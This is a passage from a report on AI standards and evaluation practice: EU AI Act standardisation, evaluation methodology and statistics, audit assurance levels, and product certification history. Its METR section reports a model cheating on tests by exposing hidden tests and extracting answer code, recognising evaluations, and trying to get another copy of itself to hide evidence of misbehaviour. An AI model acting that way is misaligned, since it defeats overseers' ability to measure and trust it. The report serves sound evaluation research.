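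1. Someone proposes a standard, and the committee's members decide whether to take it on. ISO ballots on new proposals run for eight or twelve weeks, judging by the July entries in ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026). JTC 21 had adopted the proposal for EN 18286 by September 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation.
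2. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until most of them can accept it. For EN 18286 this took about 13 months.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments from anyone interested. CEN's *prEN 18286* dates the start of this step to 30 October 2025.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the members vote on the final text. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* records, more than seven months after the enquiry began.
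5. The standards body publishes the text, which happened in July 2026. For a standard that supports EU law, the European Commission then checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard benefit from a legal presumption that they comply. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date this took effect.
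6. Committees normally review a standard within five years, and a revision repeats most of these steps.

EN 18286 took at least 25 months from accepted proposal to legal effect. That is not unusually slow, since the new ISO projects on the July list have target times of 24 or 36 months.

Models change much faster than standards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its first users in the month the vote on EN 18286 closed, and by September SecureBio had tested the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. If a committee had started turning SecureBio's knowledge tests into a standard in autumn 2024, with the human experts' score as the warning threshold, the standard would have come into force after Sol had crossed that threshold on every test.

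### Management, methods and results

Standards for AI can cover how a company manages its work, how to carry out a test, or what result a model must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, and EN 18286 are both of the first kind, called management standards. A test-method standard for refusals would specify how many harmful prompts to use, how many times to try each one, and who judges whether an answer counts as a refusal. A result standard would add a pass mark, such as refusing 95% of high-risk prompts.

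A certificate of good management is weak evidence of how a model behaves because the auditor examines the company. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer of SecureBio's high-risk prompts than the best models, yet the developers of all these models could hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. An auditor would check that each company assesses its risks, makes someone responsible for them, keeps records and follows up problems, but the standard sets no refusal rate. The certificate still has some value, since an evaluator can do little with a company that can't say which version of a model it tested.

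The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not suitable even for Article 17, the AI Act's requirement on quality management. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited basic differences between the two management systems in their purpose and in the meaning of "risk". ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

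After two years of work, the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, but it doesn't include a test for evaluators to run. A company could follow it faithfully and still build a model that helps an attacker.

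Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that a company can demonstrate compliance objectively. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard does not fit this second criterion well, but JTC 21 had to write one because Article 17 requires a management system.

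### Where the main work stands

JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal. The published documents include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so the count overstates the committee's progress.

The AI Act standards were originally due in April 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows delivery slipping to the second half of 2026. Some of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 had also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because it believed Europe had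 specific needs.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two bodies agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their objection is serious because agreement among many parties is the main thing that distinguishes a formal standard from a company's own document.

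The risk management standard, EN 18228, matters more to evaluators than EN 18286 does, and it is further behind. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the working group finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope, before public enquiry. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). That leaves very little time to deal with comments before the end of the year, when the standard was due.

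Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes a proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The rules for systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring would apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU has since amended the Act, which is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

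None of this work is aimed mainly at frontier models. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) points out that JTC 21 writes standards primarily for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely instead on the Code of Practice, which the paper calls a bridge until formal standards exist.

ISO and IEC also have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts on verification and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The series is closer to what METR or SecureBio does than ISO/IEC 42001 is. But it has to cover every kind of AI system, and a method general enough for both a chatbot and a tumour detector will leave most of the choices in a biology test to the evaluator.

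In the United States, NIST tries to shorten the early steps. Its outline on testing, evaluation, verification and validation is part of a project in which NIST staff write a first draft, take comments from anyone, and then offer the result to a standards body as a starting point for the formal procedure. US CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks doesn't need a vote by national bodies. It is voluntary, so its influence depends on how far evaluators and developers choose to follow it.

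MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, went directly to building a shared test. Its AILuminate benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard and grades systems on a common scale, which makes it both a test method and something close to a result standard. MLCommons can replace prompts without getting approval from dozens of national bodies. However, AILuminate measures how often a system gives unsafe answers, so a good grade doesn't show what a model could do with its safeguards removed.

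### Who takes part in the drafting

An evaluator in Europe normally joins JTC 21 through its national standards body, which appoints the experts. Groups outside the technology industry have joined this way. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission also lists Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias, among the active civil society participants.

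The Commission's list doesn't mention METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio, but it is only a list of examples. Outsiders can't check further, because JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

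Working documents are confidential too. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) can only refer readers to their national standards body for details of a draft. This is a particular problem for test methods, because an evaluator on the committee who suspects that a draft test is easy to game can't post the passage and ask colleagues to try it. Her colleagues have to wait for the public enquiry, and by then the working group may have spent a year on the text.

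Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy and what it saw as the dominance of large technology companies. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and a head count doesn't show who does the drafting. A company that can assign someone to a committee full time will usually have more influence than an academic who joins when teaching allows.

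The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. It would, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that it would have to assess how publishing this information would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

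The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this in a letter of April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she went further and asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

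The documents are not prohibitively expensive. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40, and the finished EN 18286 from €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Staff time costs far more. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and the trade unions' confederation €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that even with this support, such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. AI evaluators have no equivalent grant. A nonprofit with a few people who understand biology tests has to choose between sending one of them to two years of meetings and having her test the next model.

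Many evaluators have therefore worked outside the formal standards process. METR belongs to NIST's consortium, and the AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1 itself instead of taking it through a national body. Both routes are quicker, but a document written by evaluators for evaluators lacks the agreement of developers and governments that would come with a formal standard.

### Who should write the test in the first place

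A standards committee usually starts with methods that someone has already tried, so it matters who devises them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 memo that came out of a workshop and has several Oxford researchers among its authors, compare four approaches:

- A government institute develops the test itself. It can use classified information and is independent of developers, but this takes a lot of public money and does little to build up other evaluators.
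- A government institute works with contracted experts. It gains their knowledge and keeps oversight, at the price of more coordination.
- Outside groups develop tests with grants from governments or companies. They can experiment and repeat one another's work, but it is harder for the funder to control quality.
- The developer does it. It has the expertise and access, and also the clearest conflict of interest.

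The memo lists eight criteria for choosing between them (nine according to its abstract). Four concern the risk and four concern the method. The criteria can be applied to a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the kind of study that could fill the gap in SecureBio's findings on that model.

| Criterion | Applied to a laboratory study with novices |
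|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | High: the designers must know which steps beginners fail at |
| Sensitivity of the information | Low, if the tasks are harmless and use published methods |
| Urgency | High: the model already outscores experts on written tests |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for a developer alone, since most of the damage would fall on the public |
| Access to the model | Little to design the study, but an unfiltered version to run it |
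| Cost | High: participants, supervisors and laboratory space |
| Skill in the method | Experience with trials on people, more than with AI engineering |
| Ease of checking | Good, if the plan and data are available to another group |

The memo then covers who could develop the test and who should. Specialist nonprofits and universities could do this one, and so could an AI developer or a government institute that hired the right people. Who should do it depends on how quickly each could work, how independent each is, and whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

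For a study of this type, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. But they would have government itself run any test that tries to extract detailed weapon instructions using full access to the model, because such a test may need classified information.

The memo's answer for the novice study seems right, but its claim that such studies will be relatively cheap is doubtful for anything done at a laboratory bench, even if they involve no long technical process. If each study is expensive, a government may be able to fund only one group, and would then lose the independent repetition that makes outside development attractive. People from SecureBio and Apollo Research, which could receive such grants, helped write the memo, though it says that its authors don't necessarily agree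 with every point.

According to the memo, evaluators also have a practical reason to care about standards, because a public body can more easily check a test that follows an existing standard or that other researchers have repeated. Good standards would therefore let governments rely on tests from a wider range of groups, including developers.

### Scale AI's agreement with the US institute

In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, announced an arrangement with the US AI Safety Institute (now US CAISI). Scale AI said that its research arm and the institute would jointly develop new tests, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could have Scale AI test a model, and could then choose to share the results with government institutes in other countries. The US institute would use the data to inform standards and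 policy.

Under the plan, a developer could test once instead of separately for each government, the institute would not have to build its own testing facilities, and people writing standards would see how a method worked on many models. But testing and sharing the results were both voluntary, so a developer could keep a bad result from foreign governments.

Scale promised further details within weeks. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute, and that month Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Any rival developer that used the scheme after that would have given an unreleased model to a company nearly half owned by a competitor. Scale's neutrality was open to question even before Meta invested, because it depended on developers as customers. It is unclear whether any developer used the joint tests, or whether any of the tests influenced a standard.

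### Do early standards freeze bad tests?

A standard adopted too early can require evaluators to use a flawed method. In UK AISI's simulated cyber-attack range, a model did much better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million. If a committee had already set the standard at 10 million, every evaluator that followed it would have underestimated the model. Their results would have agreed with one another, making the mistake harder to notice, and correcting it would have required a new draft, enquiry and vote.

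A fixed test also gives developers something to train for. Even an informal signal from government can reduce the variety of tests. Thurnherr and colleagues favour official guidance on which tests are needed, but caution that overconfident expectations could discourage outside groups from trying anything else.

Waiting has drawbacks too, because results stay hard to compare. Christoph points out that without agreed methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore can't simply reuse a report written for the EU's AI Office. Each government would then ask for its own report, and the few qualified evaluators would spend their time repeating work. A developer could also pick the evaluator whose method gives the most favorable result, and nobody could show that the method was unusual.

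Christoph proposes standardising the report and leaving the method open. In every evaluation summary, evaluators would state which version of the model they tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used, and which hazards they covered. The international network of government institutes has been working on best practice for this kind of reporting. Christoph also cites a proposal by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, for an EU task force on evaluation standards. The task force would judge methods by whether they measure what they are meant to, whether the findings hold in other settings, whether someone else can reproduce the findings, and whether other countries can use the methods.

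A common report format would be useful now because it would show readers when scores aren't comparable, for example when one evaluation used 10 million tokens and another used 100 million. To produce comparable scores, evaluators need to run some of the same tests under the same conditions. Those tests need an owner that can replace them within months, as MLCommons can with AILuminate and a formal committee can't. Formal standards are better suited to terms, record-keeping and the contents of a report, which should still make sense two years after they are proposed. Pass marks should be standardized last, because passing may give a developer a reason to stop looking for problems.

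## When is an evaluation result sound enough to rely on?

A common report format would tell readers how an evaluator got a score, but they would still have to decide whether the score supports the claim. How good the evidence needs to be depends on the decision. INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators who are short of time to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A quick test that finds a dangerous ability may be enough to delay a release. A claim that the ability is absent needs much more support, and five conditions matter especially for claims of that kind:

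- The test measures what the claim is about.
- The model had a fair chance to show its ability.
- The evaluator states the uncertainty.
- Another team could repeat the work.
- The result holds outside the test.

*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, touches on all five and says most about giving the model a fair chance. It covers only automated tests of capability, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers. It leaves out the interpretation of results, the design of new tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies with people, and tests of agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools. Much of the advice also applies to agents, and the network plans further guidance on them, but the document does not currently cover UK AISI's cyber ranges or METR's time horizon.

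### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

A claim that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons is about what people could do with it, whereas a multiple-choice virology test measures what the model knows. The network wants evaluators to define an ability in testable terms before they choose a test, say what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately. It also wants them to record whether the test measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest. For example, SecureBio's written tests of GPT-5.6 Sol measure knowledge directly but are only related to success in laboratory work.

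The network warns that automatic marking can distort what a test measures, because evaluators may drift towards abilities that a machine can mark easily. Automatic markers can also be wrong. Members of the network studied this in a joint exercise on AI agents, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judge models disagreed with human annotators about whether an agent had behaved safely in roughly 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The agents' best pass rate in any language was about 57%, so errors of this size could easily change a conclusion. The network recommends checking a judge model against human judgements on a representative sample.

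### Did the model have a fair chance?

Evaluators usually have to adjust their prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. If they stop too early, they underestimate the model. But if they keep adjusting on the same questions they later report results for, they tailor the set-up to those questions and overestimate it. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

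Following this advice makes the final score less precise when the test is small. A test with 100 questions would leave about 25 for the final score, and if the model got half of them right, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. The network accepts that the proportions should vary with the size of the test.

Token budgets are harder to set because models use them so differently. In the cyber part of the joint exercise, institutes ran two open-source models, Model E and Model F, on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Model E hit the lower limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but mostly used the extra tokens without making progress. The newer models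 on UK AISI's cyber range were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would be far too low for them.

UK AISI nevertheless caps a separate set of shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for UK AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. The capped scores are useful for comparing models over time, but they understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do with the same model.

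A model may also fail because the test is broken. Models E and F ran into bugs in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. On Intercode, an automated search of the transcripts flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard mainly because of these problems.

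### What can ten runs show?

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

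Suppose that each run is an independent attempt with the same unknown chance of success. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that chance, using a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time over many repetitions. For *x* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

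For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 36% plus or minus 25 percentage points, or about 11–60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31–83%. The two intervals overlap substantially. Comparing the two results directly is also inconclusive, because Fisher's exact test shows that if both versions were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need about 40 runs of each version, at up to 100 million tokens per run.

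Other evidence suggests the later version is stronger. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed that range before. Counting completed steps gets more information from each expensive run than recording only whether the model finished. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

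Whether ten runs are enough depends on the claim. One success is enough to show that a model can complete the range. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and would have about a 97% chance of getting it if the true success rate were 30%, or about 69% if it were 11%, the bottom of the interval. But ten failures in ten runs are poor evidence that a model can't do something, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 28%.

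The joint exercise found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so ten attempts were barely better than five. In a set of many tasks, much of the uncertainty can come from differences between the tasks, which extra attempts at the same tasks don't reduce. With a single cyber range, more runs are the only way to narrow the estimate, so five may not be enough.

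Repeated attempts are useful even when the set of tasks is large. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. A single attempt at each task would have given a rather arbitrary list of the tasks either model could solve.

### One model, three time horizons

METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

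| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures shows what the model achieved within the rules, but it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for programming when it found the answer instead.

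The shortage of long tasks makes this worse. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Similarly, only six of UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they can't show the limit of its ability.

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (270 hours) is about 24 times the lowest (11 hours). A developer that wanted its model to stay below a risk threshold would prefer the lower estimate, and one advertising to programmers would prefer the higher. If an evaluator chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, readers couldn't tell whether it had a good reason or just liked the result. This isn't a concern here because METR already had a standard rule and also published the alternatives.

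A full rule would also say how the evaluator will look for cheating, who decides doubtful cases, and how much cheating makes the measurement invalid. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the evaluator should also decide the wording in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which evaluators record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Preregistration could have committed METR to reporting that the test had failed, though it would not have made 11.3 hours an accurate estimate.

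METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That inference is reasonable, but the check is only partly independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

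### Could another team repeat the work?

Published results rarely include enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Where a developer and a third party had reported on the same thing, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers had filled in none.

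Repetition is rare as well. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about 52% of groups. Legitimate differences in set-up probably explain some of this, but readers can't tell when the settings are missing. These figures come from public reporting. Confidential tests of dangerous abilities are even harder to repeat, because the questions are secret and the developer may never release the version that the evaluator tested.

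The network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and any judge model's decisions, along with the settings and the exact versions of the model and test code. For confidential work, Brundage and colleagues want enough documentation for another auditor or an oversight body to verify the results. A second team won't get identical answers, since a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how a provider batches requests. But the two teams' results should agree within each team's stated uncertainty.

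Summaries are a poor substitute for full reports because the two can disagree. The full report on the joint exercise found that higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance, but UK AISI's own summary attributes the effect to Model F.

### How laboratories check one another

Laboratories that test water or blood routinely use proficiency testing to check whether they get the same answer. An organiser divides a well-mixed sample into identical portions and sends them to many laboratories, which measure them by their usual methods without seeing one another's results. The organiser subtracts a reference value, taken from a specialist laboratory or from the participants' consensus, from each result and divides the difference by an agreed standard deviation. If the reference value for lead in water is 10 micrograms per litre and the agreed standard deviation is 1, a laboratory that reports 10.8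 scores 0.8, which is fine. One that reports 13.5 scores 3.5, and by the usual convention a laboratory that scores above 3 has to find out what went wrong.

In an AI equivalent, every evaluator would have to test the same frozen version of a model through the same service, with the same safeguards. The service matters because providers can run the same model at different numerical precision or let it read different amounts of text. Evaluators would also have to work separately, report on a common scale, and run enough attempts to distinguish differences between evaluators from chance. Open-weight models would be the easiest to use as samples, since evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test them.

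The main obstacle is establishing a reference value, because nobody knows how good a model really is at planning a cyber attack. A consensus among evaluators could be wrong if they all used too small a budget. The organiser could instead train a model with a specific hidden ability or flaw and see which evaluators find it. This would test their skill at finding planted problems, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

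The joint exercise by the UK and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office is the closest thing so far to a test of whether separate institutes get the same result. They began the cyber part from a shared baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then varied different settings, so the exercise shows more about how sensitive scores are to those settings than about whether the institutes would independently agree. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes clear that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

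Most of the changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and the only other significant effect in the main statistical analysis was that of temperature on Model E. Removing one software tool lowered success only slightly because the models found other ways to do the tasks, though Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode without its Python tool. The results are only partly reassuring, because the exercise had limited statistical power and just two models in its cyber part, and the network's earlier exercises showed that small changes in method could have large effects. The institutes could learn more about their own reliability if each ran the same baseline separately and published its score.

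### Does the result hold outside the test?

UK AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. UK AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it is building ranges with monitoring and real-time response to test this.

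Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and a lead author on *Evaluation Cards*, said that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

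The result of even a realistic test can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. They want each finding to specify the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it applies to, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. A product name isn't specific enough, because one name can cover more than one version, as with Mythos Preview.

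### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, which matters more for some results than for others. If a model completes a cyber range, it has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, because the model could have held back. Good behaviour is the least informative, because a model that would misbehave unobserved might behave well whenever it detects an evaluation.

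Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models think nobody is watching. Mallen, who is more positive about the findings so far, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't doing so for some very long-term goal.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, and the network recommends reporting any they find. A lack of such signs doesn't show that the model took the test for real use, and measuring unspoken recognition is an open research problem. One suggestion from the joint exercise is to make tasks and tools more realistic, which may help but becomes harder as models get better at telling tests from real use.

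METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of being tested. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this misconduct, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch more dangerous tendencies too. I find that inference fragile, since monitoring catches fairly overt misconduct most easily.

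METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer visible faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection. It adds that testing before release can't settle whether this has happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator with deep access can also check more of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so a high-assurance audit could find that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

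| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still assumes | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests several versions of one system over a few weeks or months and reads a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Testing of this length and depth found no sign of a given dangerous ability |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the deployed one | The sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release procedure |
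| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies records and hardware continuously and makes unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat |

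The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, far less time than even an AAL-1 audit normally takes.

A higher AAL doesn't make a bad measurement reliable. An auditor with access to every log could still use a test that measures the wrong thing or draw too strong a conclusion from ten runs. The extra access mainly helps auditors find problems that testing one model can't reveal, such as selective reporting at AAL-2 and hidden training runs at AAL-3.

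Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve at present and AAL-4 infeasible. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors have to account for how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard to do well. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports.

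At AAL-4, auditors must assume that the company may tamper with the evidence. They would need logs that reveal any alteration, hardware that can prove what it has been running, and destructive tests on samples of chips. Some of the necessary components exist. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a way for the developer and evaluator each to keep their information private during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The authors thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, because the accreditation programme for auditors is still a proposal.

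## How do product testing and certification link standards to makers?

Accreditation for AI auditors may be some way off, but American makers of electrical equipment have worked under a comparable scheme since 1988. They can take a new product to any of about 20 private laboratories that the government recognises. The laboratory tests the product against a published standard. If it passes, the laboratory lets the maker add a mark that employers and safety inspectors know.

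### Underwriters Laboratories

The best known of these laboratories grew out of insurers' worries about fire. At the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the Palace of Electricity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The city's fire insurance authorities turned to William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* recounts that he opened a testing laboratory in 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. The laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901. Insurers had good reason to want tests that found faulty products, because they paid when one burned down a building.

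UL soon began writing standards as well as testing products against them. It published its first, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and has created more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. By the late 1990s its income came from testing and service fees paid by makers.

UL Standards & Engagement now handles the standards, and a separate organisation, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products. The standards organisation was the sole owner of UL Solutions until the testing company's first public sale of shares (UL Solutions, *S-1/A*, 2024). It is still the controlling stockholder of the company, which took in $3.05 billion in 2025 and served more than 80,000 customers (UL Solutions, 2026). It could therefore gain from a standard that requires a lot of testing. Competitors can also test to UL's standards, which limits UL Solutions' advantage but not the standards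 organisation's temptation to require more tests.

### From sample to mark

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to use certain kinds of equipment only if a recognised laboratory has approved them. OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019) sets out what the laboratory has to do:

1. The maker signs a contract and submits a sample. The contract lets the laboratory enter the factory without notice, take further samples from production or stock, and read the production records.
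2. Engineers check the sample against each section of the standard and write down the evidence. They give a reason for any section they skip. If the product fails, they can explain why, but they may not redesign it.
3. An inspector visits the factory before any certified goods leave it, unless the laboratory already inspects that site. The factory must be able to trace batches, isolate defective goods, and keep its quality staff separate from its production staff.
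4. The laboratory certifies the product and records its critical components, the factories that make it, and any limits on its use. The maker can then apply the mark.
5. Inspectors return unannounced at least twice a year. They come at least four times a year if the product is for hazardous locations or if they suspect the maker of cutting corners. At least once every two years they examine a representative sample of each product by hand.
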